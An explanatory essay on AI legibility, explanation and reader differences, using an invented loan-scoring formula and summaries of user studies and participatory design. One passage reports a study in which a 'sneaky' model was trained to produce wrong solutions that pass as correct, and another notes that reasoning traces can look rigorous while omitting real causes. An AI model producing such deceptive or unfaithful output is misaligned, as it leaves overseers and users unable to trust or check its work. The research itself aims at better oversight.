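# Making AI outputs understandable to readers with different expertise, interests and familiarity

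## What makes an AI output legible, and to whom

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow an AI output and use it for a given purpose, including noticing when it is wrong. The output may be a credit score, a medical classification, computer code or a paragraph of advice. A reader is anyone who has to make sense of it: a developer, a professional user, an auditor, an affected person, or another AI model that receives the text as input. An affected person is someone the output is about, even if they never use the system.

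The subject is older than present-day AI. The expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s applied rules that engineers had drawn from specialists in medicine, engineering and geology, and developers could print a record of every rule a program had applied. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recounts that developers found these records complex and hard to interpret, while the specialists did not recognise the reasoning as anything they would do. The vocabulary has also never been settled. Expert witnesses to a UK parliamentary committee used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably.

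An explanation is any account of why or how a system produced an output, given along with that output. Some outputs are legible without one. For example, anyone can check that a list of names is in alphabetical order without knowing how the program sorted it. Readers may also fail to understand an explanation, since it is itself text or a picture.

### A loan refusal and its readers

Take an invented example. A lender scores each applicant with one formula and approves everyone who reaches 40:

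score = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in the job − 8 × missed payments

An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has held her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 30 + 4 − 8 = 26, and the lender refuses her.

Suppose the program prints only "26, refuse". The engineer who maintains it can recompute the 26 and confirm that the software works. A loan officer deciding whether to make an exception also needs the 40. An auditor who suspects that the formula penalizes young workers, who have had less time to build up years in a job, can learn almost nothing from a single score, however clearly the program prints it. The applicant cannot see that a missed payment counted against her, though she may be the only person who knows that the bank recorded it by mistake. The full formula would let her see that the payment counted, but it would not help her much if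 she wanted to know where else to borrow.

Whether an AI output is legible depends on who is reading it and for what purpose. A claim that an output is legible is therefore incomplete unless it names the reader.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. For the refused applicant, counting from zero, the numbers are +30 for income, +4 for time in the job and −8 for the missed payment. The lender's formula is a plain sum, so anyone can read these numbers directly from it. That isn't possible with a neural network, so developers estimate them with tools such as LIME, which builds a simpler model to approximate the network around a single case. For images, the result is often a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions coloured in. Preece and colleagues warn that many attribution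 methods are unstable or unreliable. They also describe two ways a user can go wrong with a saliency map. She may find the coloured region meaningless, so that the system seems alien, or find it so sensible that it merely confirms what she already thought.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. If the applicant had earned €4,400 a month, she would have scored 40 and the lender would have approved her. She can understand this without knowing the weights, which is why *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) recommends turning statistical relationships into counterfactual explanations that people can act on. But this explanation leaves out a lot, including that without the missed payment she would have scored 34 and still been refused. Other changes would also have raised her score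 to 40, so two true explanations can give different reasons.

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer. If the lender passed applications to a language model, the trace would be the text before the word "refuse". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers. That reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else can use the trace, so a trace can be hard to use even though it looks like the most generous of the three explanations, since it is ordinary prose that the model produces anyway. For several commercial models, outsiders get only a summary of the trace.

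### Three uses of the word

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) called an explanation legible if its reader could understand it fully enough to spot any error. They compared this to courts publishing written opinions to support their decisions. Their study used grade-school mathematics and measured legibility to humans by how accurately people with limited time could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The underlying property is checkability, which means that a weaker reader accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Both conditions are necessary, since a reader who approves everything also accepts every correct output. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct answers alone made its solutions harder to check. Training it against a weaker checker made them easier to check but reduced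 its accuracy somewhat. The accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct is called the legibility tax.

Roboticists used the word "legible" earlier, to describe movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls motion legible when an observer can infer the goal from the movement, and predictable when an observer who already knows the goal would have expected that movement. If a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that sit side by side, an observer would expect it to reach straight for the cup. Swinging wide to the left is less expected, but it rules out the right cup sooner. The paper's experiments supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict. They can also conflict in prose, as when a refusal letter uses the standard wording that readers expect but they can't infer from it why they were refused.

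The most recent use of "legibility" concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as browsers and databases. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus report on AI safety research, and its companion volume on agents lists legibility among ten principles for managing risk. There it means being able to represent an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. It is related to auditability, which requires an agent to leave enough of a record for someone to reconstruct what it did, but legibility requires that people can understand the record.

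These senses of "legible" differ in what the reader learns. A customer whose agent is shopping for a loan may see early on that it is heading for a particular bank (the robot sense) and understand why it rejected the others (the agent sense), but still not know whether the repayment figure is right (the sense Kirchner and colleagues use). Only the last sense includes a test of whether readers can spot errors. "Accessible" is a looser standard, and a developer could sincerely believe a document met it without testing it on a reader.

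Measuring legibility requires choosing a reader first. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) chose a person with the same language ability as whoever asked the question. On their scale of 0 to 4, a clear chain of thought in Chinese scores 0 if the question was in English, while a muddled and mistaken one can score 4 if the reader can follow it. The five models they tested averaged between 97 and just under 100 per cent of the maximum score, although a language model did the grading instead of people.

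Roytburg and colleagues tested whether the opening part of a stronger AI model's trace helped weaker models, acting as readers, finish the problem correctly. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces but ranked seventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first for usefulness and tenth for brevity. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi was among the most accurate. The usefulness ranking changed little when one weak reader replaced another (rank correlation 0.90). Legibility therefore depends on the reader, but similar readers with the same purpose largely agree on it, so a writer can aim for what works for them.

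### Legible, faithful, persuasive

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts it with plausibility, which requires only that an explanation sound reasonable to people. Persuasiveness is a third property, the degree to which a text makes readers believe it. The invented lender can give an explanation that has any one of these properties without the other two.

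- Legible only: a note to the applicant reads "30 + 4 − 8 = 36, below 40, refused". She can follow it and sees the slip at once, so it does not persuade her. Nor is it faithful, because the program computed 26.
- Faithful only: the lender sends her a complete log of the machine instructions that the program executed. Every line is accurate, and she can neither follow it nor draw any conviction from it.
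- Persuasive only: a courteous letter refers to "a careful assessment of your overall financial profile". She believes it. It mentions none of the three inputs and leaves her nothing to check.

Experiments also show that AI outputs can be persuasive without being correct. Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would pass as right, and people became worse at judging its solutions as training went on. A useful measure of this danger is false trust, the percentage of wrong answers among those a reader judges correct. Someone who accepts ten answers, three of them wrong, has a false trust of 30 per cent. Reasoning traces carry the same risk even when the model was not trained to mislead. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a trace can read like a logical derivation while omitting factors that affected the answer, and its apparent rigour may give people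 in high-stakes settings too much confidence.

Researchers disagree about how faithfully language models explain their own behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) states that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so they give real but limited information about how a model decides.

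Legibility and faithfulness may still rise and fall together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training for correctness alone lowered them by 2.1. Both changes are small, and an AI model again did the scoring.

Whether a reader needs faithfulness depends on the purpose. Kirchner and colleagues set it aside because a proof is right or wrong however its author arrived at it. But if the refused applicant wants to contest the decision, she needs to know how the lender reached it, and she can't learn that from a sound argument for refusing her that somebody wrote afterwards.

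### How readers differ

People often have technical expertise without knowing the subject, or the reverse. A statistician knows what a weight of −8 does to a score but may not know how much one missed payment matters in judging a borrower. A loan officer can judge the missed payment but may not understand the weight. The applicant may have neither kind of expertise, but she knows things about her own case that no database contains. Job titles don't show these differences, so *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes readers by their knowledge, the context it belongs to, and their goals, which it breaks down into shorter-term objectives and specific tasks.

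Interests are what readers want from an output, including what they stand to gain or lose by it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how developers use explanations to find faults, managers use them to keep a system running and justify its results to customers, and regulators and auditors use them to establish compliance. Broad groupings can hide conflicts between readers' interests. Preece and colleagues count an insurer's staff, its director and its clients all as "users" of the tool that prices the policies, although the director and a client who has been refused cover want different things from an explanation. Preece and colleagues concede in a note that people affected by a system's decisions may belong with the critics of AI instead.

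Familiarity is experience with the particular system. It gives a reader a mental model of how the system behaves, which the reader uses to predict and interpret its behavior. A loan officer who has used the system on a thousand applications knows that 26 is a low score, which an equally qualified colleague would not know on her first day. Familiarity also matters for wording. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", next to its plain equivalent, "Only owners can merge." Someone who works with these models every day may not notice the jargon.

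AI readers can also be unfamiliar with each other's writing. Sullivan and Koller trained several copies of the same small model separately on school mathematics and had the copies guess each other's answers from partial traces. In two of the three model families, copies trained with rewards for correct answers were harder for each other to follow than copies trained on worked examples. The third family showed the reverse. The result is only suggestive because the models were small and there was a single set of problems, but it counts against assuming that one AI model can automatically read another of the same make.

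### One object for several groups

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators. These people had different reasons for taking part and no common theory. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". The groups shared boundary objects, which are things flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, yet robust enough to keep one identity across all of them.

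They distinguished four types. A repository, such as a library, lets people take what they need without negotiating over purposes. An ideal type, such as the concept of a species, works for everyone because it is somewhat vague. A standardised form gathers the same information from scattered people. The collectors recorded the habitat and time of each capture without needing any evolutionary theory. The fourth type, coincident boundaries, is the most instructive for AI outputs. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological zones, but both used the same state outline. Versions of the loan refusal for different readers could likewise differ in their details but all include the three inputs, the 26, the 40 and the decision.

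Later writers used the idea more loosely. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star (2010) complained that they had concentrated on flexible interpretation and neglected how a group's work and information needs structure the object, and how people move between a loose shared form and tailored local ones. An explanation that everyone can interpret as they please has only the first of these three components. In AI governance, *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) applies the concept to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings that bring technical and regulatory participants together, and treats the AI system and the applicable law as the boundary objects.

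The museum is an imperfect model for lending. Its director had to keep the collectors content because they could stop sending specimens, but a loan applicant has no such power over the lender, so the common outline may end up fitting only the lender's needs. Star and Griesemer admit a similar imbalance in their own account, which covers the director and the patron far more fully than the amateurs. One remedy is participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. Applicants would then have a say in what the outline contains before the lender sends its first refusal.

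## Finding out who the readers are and how they read

Before a lender can give applicants a say in what its refusals contain, it has to find out who else reads them and how each reader understands them now. A team can use interviews to list the readers, what each one has to decide or do, and the questions they ask. It can then run a small experiment in which the readers predict how the system will treat cases they have not seen, and note where the predictions are wrong. The experiment is worth doing because people can be poor judges of how well they understand a system.

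### Testing a mental model with predictions

Suppose a loan officer has seen the invented lender refuse the applicant who scored 26, and has concluded that a single missed payment rules a person out. If a researcher asks her about someone on €2,800 with one year in the job and one missed payment, she will predict a refusal. She will be right, because the applicant scores 28 + 2 − 8 = 22, below the 40 needed for approval, so her answer won't expose her mistake. The researcher needs to ask about an applicant for whom her rule and the formula give different results. Someone on €5,000 with three years in the job and one missed payment scores 50 + 6 − 8 = 48 and is approved, so if she predicts a refusal, the researcher can tell that she is using the wrong rule.

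The refused applicant may be making a different mistake. If the researcher asks her what would happen if the bank corrected its record of the missed payment, she may well expect to get the loan, but her 34 points would still be too few. The person writing the refusal letter now knows to explain that the correction wouldn't be enough. Nobody can work out a neural network's answer by hand like this, but a team can run the altered case through the network and compare the result with the reader's prediction.

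Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a similar design method by Eiband and colleagues. Experts define the mental model users should have, the team finds out what model users actually have, and the gaps between the two show what needs explaining. The result depends heavily on what the experts include in the first model. A loan officer who correctly predicts every case she handles may not need to know the system's exact weights, but the engineer does.

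Some readers run such tests unprompted. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems. Some preferred to "poke around", changing one input at a time to see how the output changed. If a system allows this, users can correct a wrong mental model before anyone has written an explanation, and the cases they choose to try suggest what they are unsure about.

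### Sorting readers by role

The quickest way to list readers is by role. Preece and colleagues distinguish four communities by what they want from an explanation. Developers want to test and repair their applications, and theorists want to understand neural networks in general. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users want to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having acted on it. Developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explanation and users generally contribute little, so a team that relies on that literature will hear least from the people who have to act on the outputs.

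An earlier scheme by the same group has six roles: the people who create a system, operate it, make decisions with its outputs, are the subject of those decisions, supplied the data that trained it, or examine it from outside. This scheme is more useful for the lender because it separates the loan officer from the applicant. It also includes people a team could easily forget, such as past borrowers whose records helped set the weights.

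The engineering association IEEE drew up another list for P7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), the standard names end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The list's main contribution is to include people who arrive after something has gone wrong and who depend on someone having kept a record. The refused applicant does not fit neatly into the list, because she does not operate the system but is more than a bystander to a decision about her own application.

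P7001 also grades what a system offers its end users, on a scale from 0 to 5:

- 0: no transparency
- 1: general information about how the system works
- 2: the same information in interactive form
- 3: answers to "why?" about particular cases
- 4: answers to "what if?"
- 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation

The scale describes the system and leaves out the reader. A lender could reach level 4 while its applicants misunderstood every answer.

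### Knowledge, goals and changing roles

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* argues that classifying people by role conflates what they know with what they need. Doctors and patients may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, yet they need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. An auditor may want the same detail about individual inputs as an engineer but lack the engineer's training. Ranking people from novice to expert does not solve this, because it ignores what they have learned from experience.

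The paper instead describes knowledge on a grid. Knowledge can be formal (theory, as in textbooks), instrumental (skill in using tools) or personal (lived experience and values), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. What the applicant knows about the bank's mistake is personal knowledge of the subject of the data. Most loan officers would have instrumental knowledge of that subject.

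The paper lists readers' needs separately. It starts with two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, and divides them into seven objectives: improving the model, complying with rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, learning how one's data is used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The next level has five concrete tasks, and a single task can serve several objectives. For example, finding a discriminatory pattern helps an engineer repair the model, an auditor check compliance, and an applicant contest a refusal.

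The interviews by Hoffman and colleagues support treating role and need separately. They expected people in different groups to need different explanations, but found this only to a limited extent. Sixteen of the 18 interviewees had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. For instance, legal and contracting professionals had similar needs because both lacked a background in computer science. End users and policy analysts both wanted to see edge cases, the unusual inputs at the limits of what a system can handle.

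The interviews also suggest that asking people "Would you like an explanation?" is a bad way to find out what they need to know. Only about half of the participants expressed any interest in one, yet eleven said they or others sometimes had to look into the technical details, and a majority wanted to know about the data that went into a system. Many had looked for a developer or an experienced colleague who could answer questions in person. One of the seven interview questions avoids the problem by asking about times when knowing more about an AI system would have helped. When a participant recalled one, the interviewer asked for details.

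The interviewees were senior or mid-career professionals with postgraduate degrees, whom the researchers found through their own contacts. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. These professionals cannot represent people whose loan applications a system has rejected. It makes sense for the lender to use the lists of roles to check that no reader is missing, and then to describe each reader by what she knows and has to do.

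### The questions readers ask

Liao and other researchers interviewed 20 designers about the questions that users ask, covering 16 AI applications. The resulting explainable AI (XAI) question bank has more than 50 questions in nine categories. The table below applies these categories, as Liao and Varshney define them, to the invented lender. The refused applicant asks all the questions except the one about falling income, which the approved applicant with 48 points asks.

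| Category | Question to the lender | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How do you score people? | The formula, and the threshold of 40 |
| Why | Why did I get 26? | 30 + 4 − 8 |
| Why not | Why did you not approve me? | You were 14 points short, and the missed payment cost you 8 |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | An income of €4,400, or €3,600 if the bank corrects its record |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before you refused me? | You would still qualify at €4,200 |
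| What if | What if I miss another payment? | Your score falls to 18 |
| Performance | How often are you wrong about people like me? | Needs repayment records, which exist only for people who got a loan |
| Data | Whose records did you use to set the weights? | Needs the history of the model |
| Output | Can anyone overrule the score? | Needs the lender's own rules |

The formula doesn't contain the answers to the questions about performance, data and output, however clearly the lender presents it. Liao and Varshney therefore argue for a definition of explanation that covers more than a model's internal workings.

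They recommend collecting the questions before choosing the type of explanation. A feature attribution answers "why?", and a counterfactual explanation answers "how to be that?". The order matters because researchers designed many of the available techniques for people who build models, and a technique that helps a developer find a fault may not answer any of an applicant's questions. The scoresheet that Winikoff and colleagues propose records which types of question a system can answer, whether it does so automatically, and how reliably its explanations match its actual reasoning. A team can compare its readers' questions with the completed sheet to see which ones would go unanswered.

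The main weakness of the question bank is that it came from designers. They may know their users well, but a refused applicant could ask something no designer has heard, such as who entered the wrong payment and who will remove it. An interviewer should begin with open questions, write down the reader's own words, and use the nine categories only at the end to check for anything not yet covered.

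### What readers do with the answers

People may ask for information that they then do nothing with. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) catalogues which information leads to which actions, based on interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers that lasted 72 minutes on average. Each doctor imagined being in charge of a hospital patient while an AI system recommended drug doses. Each teacher imagined using a system to place students in courses. Both groups looked at a mock-up of the screen and said what they would do with each part.

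The catalogue has 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions take place within the system, such as correcting an error in the data, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as recognising that there is another option.

Only five of the 12 categories concern the model and how it was made. The rest include the consequences of a decision for the user and for others, ways to get help, and what other users had decided. Participants most often mentioned outside sources they already trusted. Doctors wanted to compare a recommendation with clinical guidelines, and teachers with state standards. One doctor said that a pain specialist's rejection of a recommended drug would count for more than a junior doctor's.

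A team can use the catalogue to write down what it expects an explanation to achieve. The lender might write, "We show the loan officer the score and the threshold so that she can decide whether to make an exception." The lender can then watch what she does. If she ignores the numbers and phones the colleague who granted the last exception, a record of earlier exceptions would probably help her more than further detail about the score.

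The catalogue contains only actions that people described, since the mock-up did not respond when they used it. Mental actions account for 2,190 mentions, and all other actions for 470. The mental actions include trusting the system more, which one doctor offered as an action while conceding that it was "not an active verb". The study did not test whether such trust would be deserved, so a team can use the catalogue to see what readers are likely to do with a piece of information, but not whether they would be right to do it.

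### Three robots that acted alike

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) showed that readers can trust information they do not understand, and that their training affects why. The study compared 96 students on an undergraduate AI course, who had already taken exams on the kind of AI used in the experiment, with 83 workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who reported knowing nothing about programming or AI. All participants were adults in the United States aged 25 or under, and the groups did not differ measurably in age or education.

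Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped on another planet. To get food, they depended on robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded or failed. All three robots ran on the same program and made exactly the same moves, but each commented on them differently:

- Robot A gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders.
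- Robot B only announced its moves: "I will stand still."
- Robot C displayed a list of numbers. These were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring, and the program always chose the action with the highest value. The researchers did not label the numbers or tell participants what they were.

Participants then ranked the three robots, without ties, on five points: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they were that the robot could do its task, how intelligent it was, how friendly it was, and how willing they would be to give it another chance after it failed. They explained each ranking in writing. Because the robots behaved identically, any difference in how capable they seemed had to come from the commentary.

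Both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. Across all participants, its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times Robot B's, and Robot B's were 2.66 times Robot C's. The crowdworkers, who had no AI background, had about twice the students' odds of ranking Robot B higher, while the students had about twice the crowdworkers' odds of ranking Robot C higher. The students found Robot B easier to understand than Robot C but judged Robot C more intelligent. The crowdworkers preferred Robot B to Robot C on every point except intelligence, where they showed no preference.

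The written answers suggest why. Many students took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one. They also expected the numbers to be useful for finding faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. But Q-values show only which action the program rates highest, not why, so they would be of limited help in a repair even to a reader who understands them.

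One of the crowdworkers, by contrast, could not understand the output and for that reason "deemed it to be intelligent". Others associated numbers with precision. The crowdworkers also compared Robot B's announcements with its moves to confirm that it was doing what it said, a use its designers had not intended.

To correct their misplaced trust, students need to know what the numbers leave out, while people without training need to see that incomprehensible numbers can be worthless. Ehsan and colleagues suggest presenting numbers with words and training people on examples where the numbers are faulty or meaningless.

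The researchers could not assign anyone an AI background at random, so the students may have differed from the crowdworkers in other ways, such as their general familiarity with technology. Forced ranking also hides how strong a preference is. Someone who thought Robots B and C were equally useless still had to rank one above the other. The paper gives examples of people's reasons but does not count most of them, so it is unclear how common each mistake was.

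### Differences among lay readers

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examined whether finer differences between people affect how they use explanations. The 149 participants were aged 18 to 67, were recruited online and did not need to know anything about AI. They spent 20 minutes checking the decisions of a program that labels internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the LIME tool highlighted the ten words that had mattered most and showed their weights. In a comment complaining that people could no longer use the word "bastard", that word had a weight of 0.829 and the next most important word had a weight of 0.030.

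The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits. They compared these with how much participants engaged with the explanations, how much they trusted the system, how well they rated their own understanding of it (from 1 to 5), and how well they did on a test. The test had 12 questions and a maximum score of 15. Among other things, participants had to say what the program would predict from given words.

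Only age and openness (being curious and receptive to new ideas) were related to the test score. Older people and more open people tended to score lower. Each additional year of age went with 0.055 fewer points, so a 60-year-old would score about 2 points lower than a 20-year-old with the same personality. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

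The result for openness may not be real. Its p-value was 0.026, and with eight characteristics tested against four outcomes, about one result that strong would turn up by chance. The researchers also warn that their short questionnaire does not measure openness well. The evidence on age is stronger, but it comes from one task and one type of explanation.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Ehsan and colleagues, who found that background mattered. Part of the reason is that Ehsan and colleagues measured perceptions and did not test comprehension, and the two can be unrelated. In the comment study, the correlation between how well participants thought they understood the program and how well they did on the test was practically zero (0.014).

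That can't be the whole answer, because Nimmo and colleagues also measured perceived understanding, and age was the only recorded characteristic that predicted it, and only weakly. A better explanation is that their participants were too similar to reveal an effect of AI training. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated their experience with AI at 3.15 on average and 6 at most. Ehsan and colleagues deliberately compared people from opposite ends of the range. The two studies are compatible if lay readers are much like each other but differ from people trained in AI. Nimmo and colleagues reach a similar view and recommend that designers focus on the larger differences between groups of users.

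Neither study gave trained and untrained people the same test, so it is still unclear whether training in AI improves comprehension. There is some reason to doubt it, because the students ranked Robot C higher for understandability than the crowdworkers did, though few of the students could say what its numbers meant. Their course may have increased their confidence more than their understanding.

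### What to learn about a reader

The most useful facts about a reader are what she has to decide, what she can do about the output, and what information she has that the system lacks. The next most useful is what she gets wrong about how the system works, which an interviewer can find by asking her to predict its output in a few well-chosen cases. It also helps to ask whether she has training in AI, because that affects how she is likely to misread numbers. The results for the invented lender might fit in a small table.

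| Reader | Has to | Knows | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Keep the software working | The code and the formula | A score of 26 always ends in refusal (a loan officer can make an exception) |
| Loan officer | Decide on exceptions | How borrowers behave | One missed payment always ends in refusal (an applicant with one can score 48) |
| Auditor | Check for unfair treatment | The law | Applicants of different ages score alike because age is not an input (13 more years in the job add 26 points) |
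| Applicant | Accept, correct or contest the refusal | That the bank made a mistake | Correcting the mistake would get her the loan (she would score 34) |

The lender could correct every error in the last column with a sentence or two. Asking readers how well they understood the system would not have revealed these errors, since people with a wrong mental model may be sure of it. Proper comprehension tests are needed to find out how well a corrected version works, but the readers' predictions already show where to start revising.

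Gender and personality are not worth collecting for this purpose, and neither are small differences in AI experience among people who have little of it. Age is a reason to include older people when recruiting test readers, but it is too weak a predictor to decide which version of a letter someone should get. Collecting such details also takes up readers' time and reduces their privacy. Most applicants will get a single letter, and Nimmo and colleagues point out that a detailed user profile is only worthwhile when somebody uses a system repeatedly.

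## Designing explanations with the people they affect

A lender that knows its readers can write them a better letter, but it still decides alone what the letter says unless it uses participatory design, which gives readers a share in that decision. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the methods to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 80s, where researchers helped workers and their unions negotiate over new technology. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same years to make better office products at lower cost. Users in these companies' projects could improve a product without gaining anything themselves.

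The case for involving affected people is that they know things the designers don't. Some frameworks for explanation leave little room for this knowledge. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates patients and customers low on both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. That may be fair if the field is medicine or credit scoring, but it leaves out personal knowledge, such as a refused credit applicant's knowledge of a mistake on her record.

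### Consultation, joint design and veto

"Participation" can mean very different amounts of control. If the lender consults applicants, they comment on a draft letter and the lender decides whether to act on their comments. If applicants design the letter jointly with the lender, they help decide what goes into it from the start. If they hold a veto, the lender can't send the letter, or can't use the formula at all, until they agree. Applicants can have a role in the design or a veto without having the other.

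In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish "designing for" people from "designing with" them. They class short consultations as "designing for" because the organisers make no lasting commitment to the people they consult. They also count as participants the many people whose data trains a model, often without consent or pay. The past borrowers whose records were used to set the lender's weights participated in this sense, probably without knowing it.

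Birhane and colleagues describe two language projects that went further than consultation. In Masakhane, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and had forums where they could object to a decision or veto it. In New Zealand in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to let companies have the data. They could enforce the refusal because they held the recordings. Loan applicants have no similar leverage over the lender, so they would have a veto only if the lender or the law gave them one.

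### Three readers of a job recommendation

In *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives to help design explanations for a program that matches candidates to vacancies. They found the participants through personal connections and the Dutch recruitment agency Randstad, and each interview took about an hour.

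Every participant saw three forms of explanation. A graph showed the paths that linked a candidate to a vacancy through similar jobs and people. A text that ChatGPT wrote from the graph described the same links. A bar chart, a form of feature attribution, showed how much each item had counted. The interviewers asked what participants thought the explanation meant, whether they trusted it, how they would use it and what they would change.

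| Reader | Preferred | Reason | Also wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A short text | To judge a vacancy quickly | Salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top |
| Recruiter | A text, with a longer version available | To have arguments for persuading both sides | The CV and the vacancy, to check the match |
| Company representative | A simplified graph | To see the whole chain of reasoning at a glance | Other possible candidates |

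The bar chart failed with all three groups, partly because it ranked vacancies and candidates that the participants had never heard of. The candidates among the participants said the bars should represent their own skills instead, so that someone could see that her experience with Excel had counted but her ability to drive a truck had not. The researchers could not have learned this by just asking people to rank the three formats.

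Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected people who knew about AI to prefer the graph, but in the interviews a candidate who knew a lot about AI preferred the text, and the company representatives liked the graph without having a strong background in AI. The researchers suggest that experience of reading charts matters more. They also revised their interview guide to ask participants to put the explanation into their own words, because participants could often name the most important feature without being able to connect the steps.

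The study had only two people in each group, so its results can suggest what to try but can't establish what recruiters in general want. Its two recruiters disagreed about how long the text should be. The researchers picked recommendations that looked sensible, so the results don't show which format would help a reader notice a bad match. A recruiter who wants talking points may even prefer a text that leaves out the weaknesses. The study is titled as co-design but was closer to consultation, since the researchers chose the three formats and wrote the guidelines afterwards.

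### Reading alone and reading together

That study interviewed people one at a time, but researchers can also bring them together. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) compared 8 focus groups (31 people in total) with 12 people who worked alone. None of the participants had technical knowledge of AI. They considered an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency never put it into use and shelved it in 2021 after privacy objections.

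Participants first read a mock newspaper article with arguments for and against the system. They then received four sheets, each with a question and its answer, and could ask for any of 32 more. The sheets covered the data, how the system worked, how staff would use it, and its context, such as why the agency wanted it and who was responsible. Next, they answered four questions about Harald, a fictional job-seeker: whether he could correct his data, how the system would rate his chances, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal. Finally, they decided whether the agency should use the system.

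People who worked alone averaged about 3.2 correct answers out of four, and members of groups about 2.2. Individuals often calculated Harald's exact score, which no group managed. This doesn't prove that groups understand less, because 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university and they had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15. In one group of job trainers who already knew each other, all five members answered every question correctly.

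In groups, when one member was stuck on the numbers, another could explain them. In a group of training staff, someone read out the scores of two example job-seekers. The system gave a woman with a degree who would work in IT a 30 per cent chance of employment, and a man with only compulsory schooling who worked as a cleaner 52 per cent. The others then began to question the system. Several people who had worked alone said they missed this kind of exchange. In the journal version, Schmude and colleagues (2026) conclude that groups can pool their thinking but depend heavily on how their members get on, while people alone concentrate better but have nobody to argue with.

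The groups worked worst for job-seekers, the people the system would have scored. In both job-seeker groups, members gave up on the explanations and did not help each other. "I'm too stupid for that," one said. Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, which were hard to understand even though every word was familiar. Schmude and colleagues recommend designing explanations with the people they affect, and starting groups of strangers on a simple task they can solve together.

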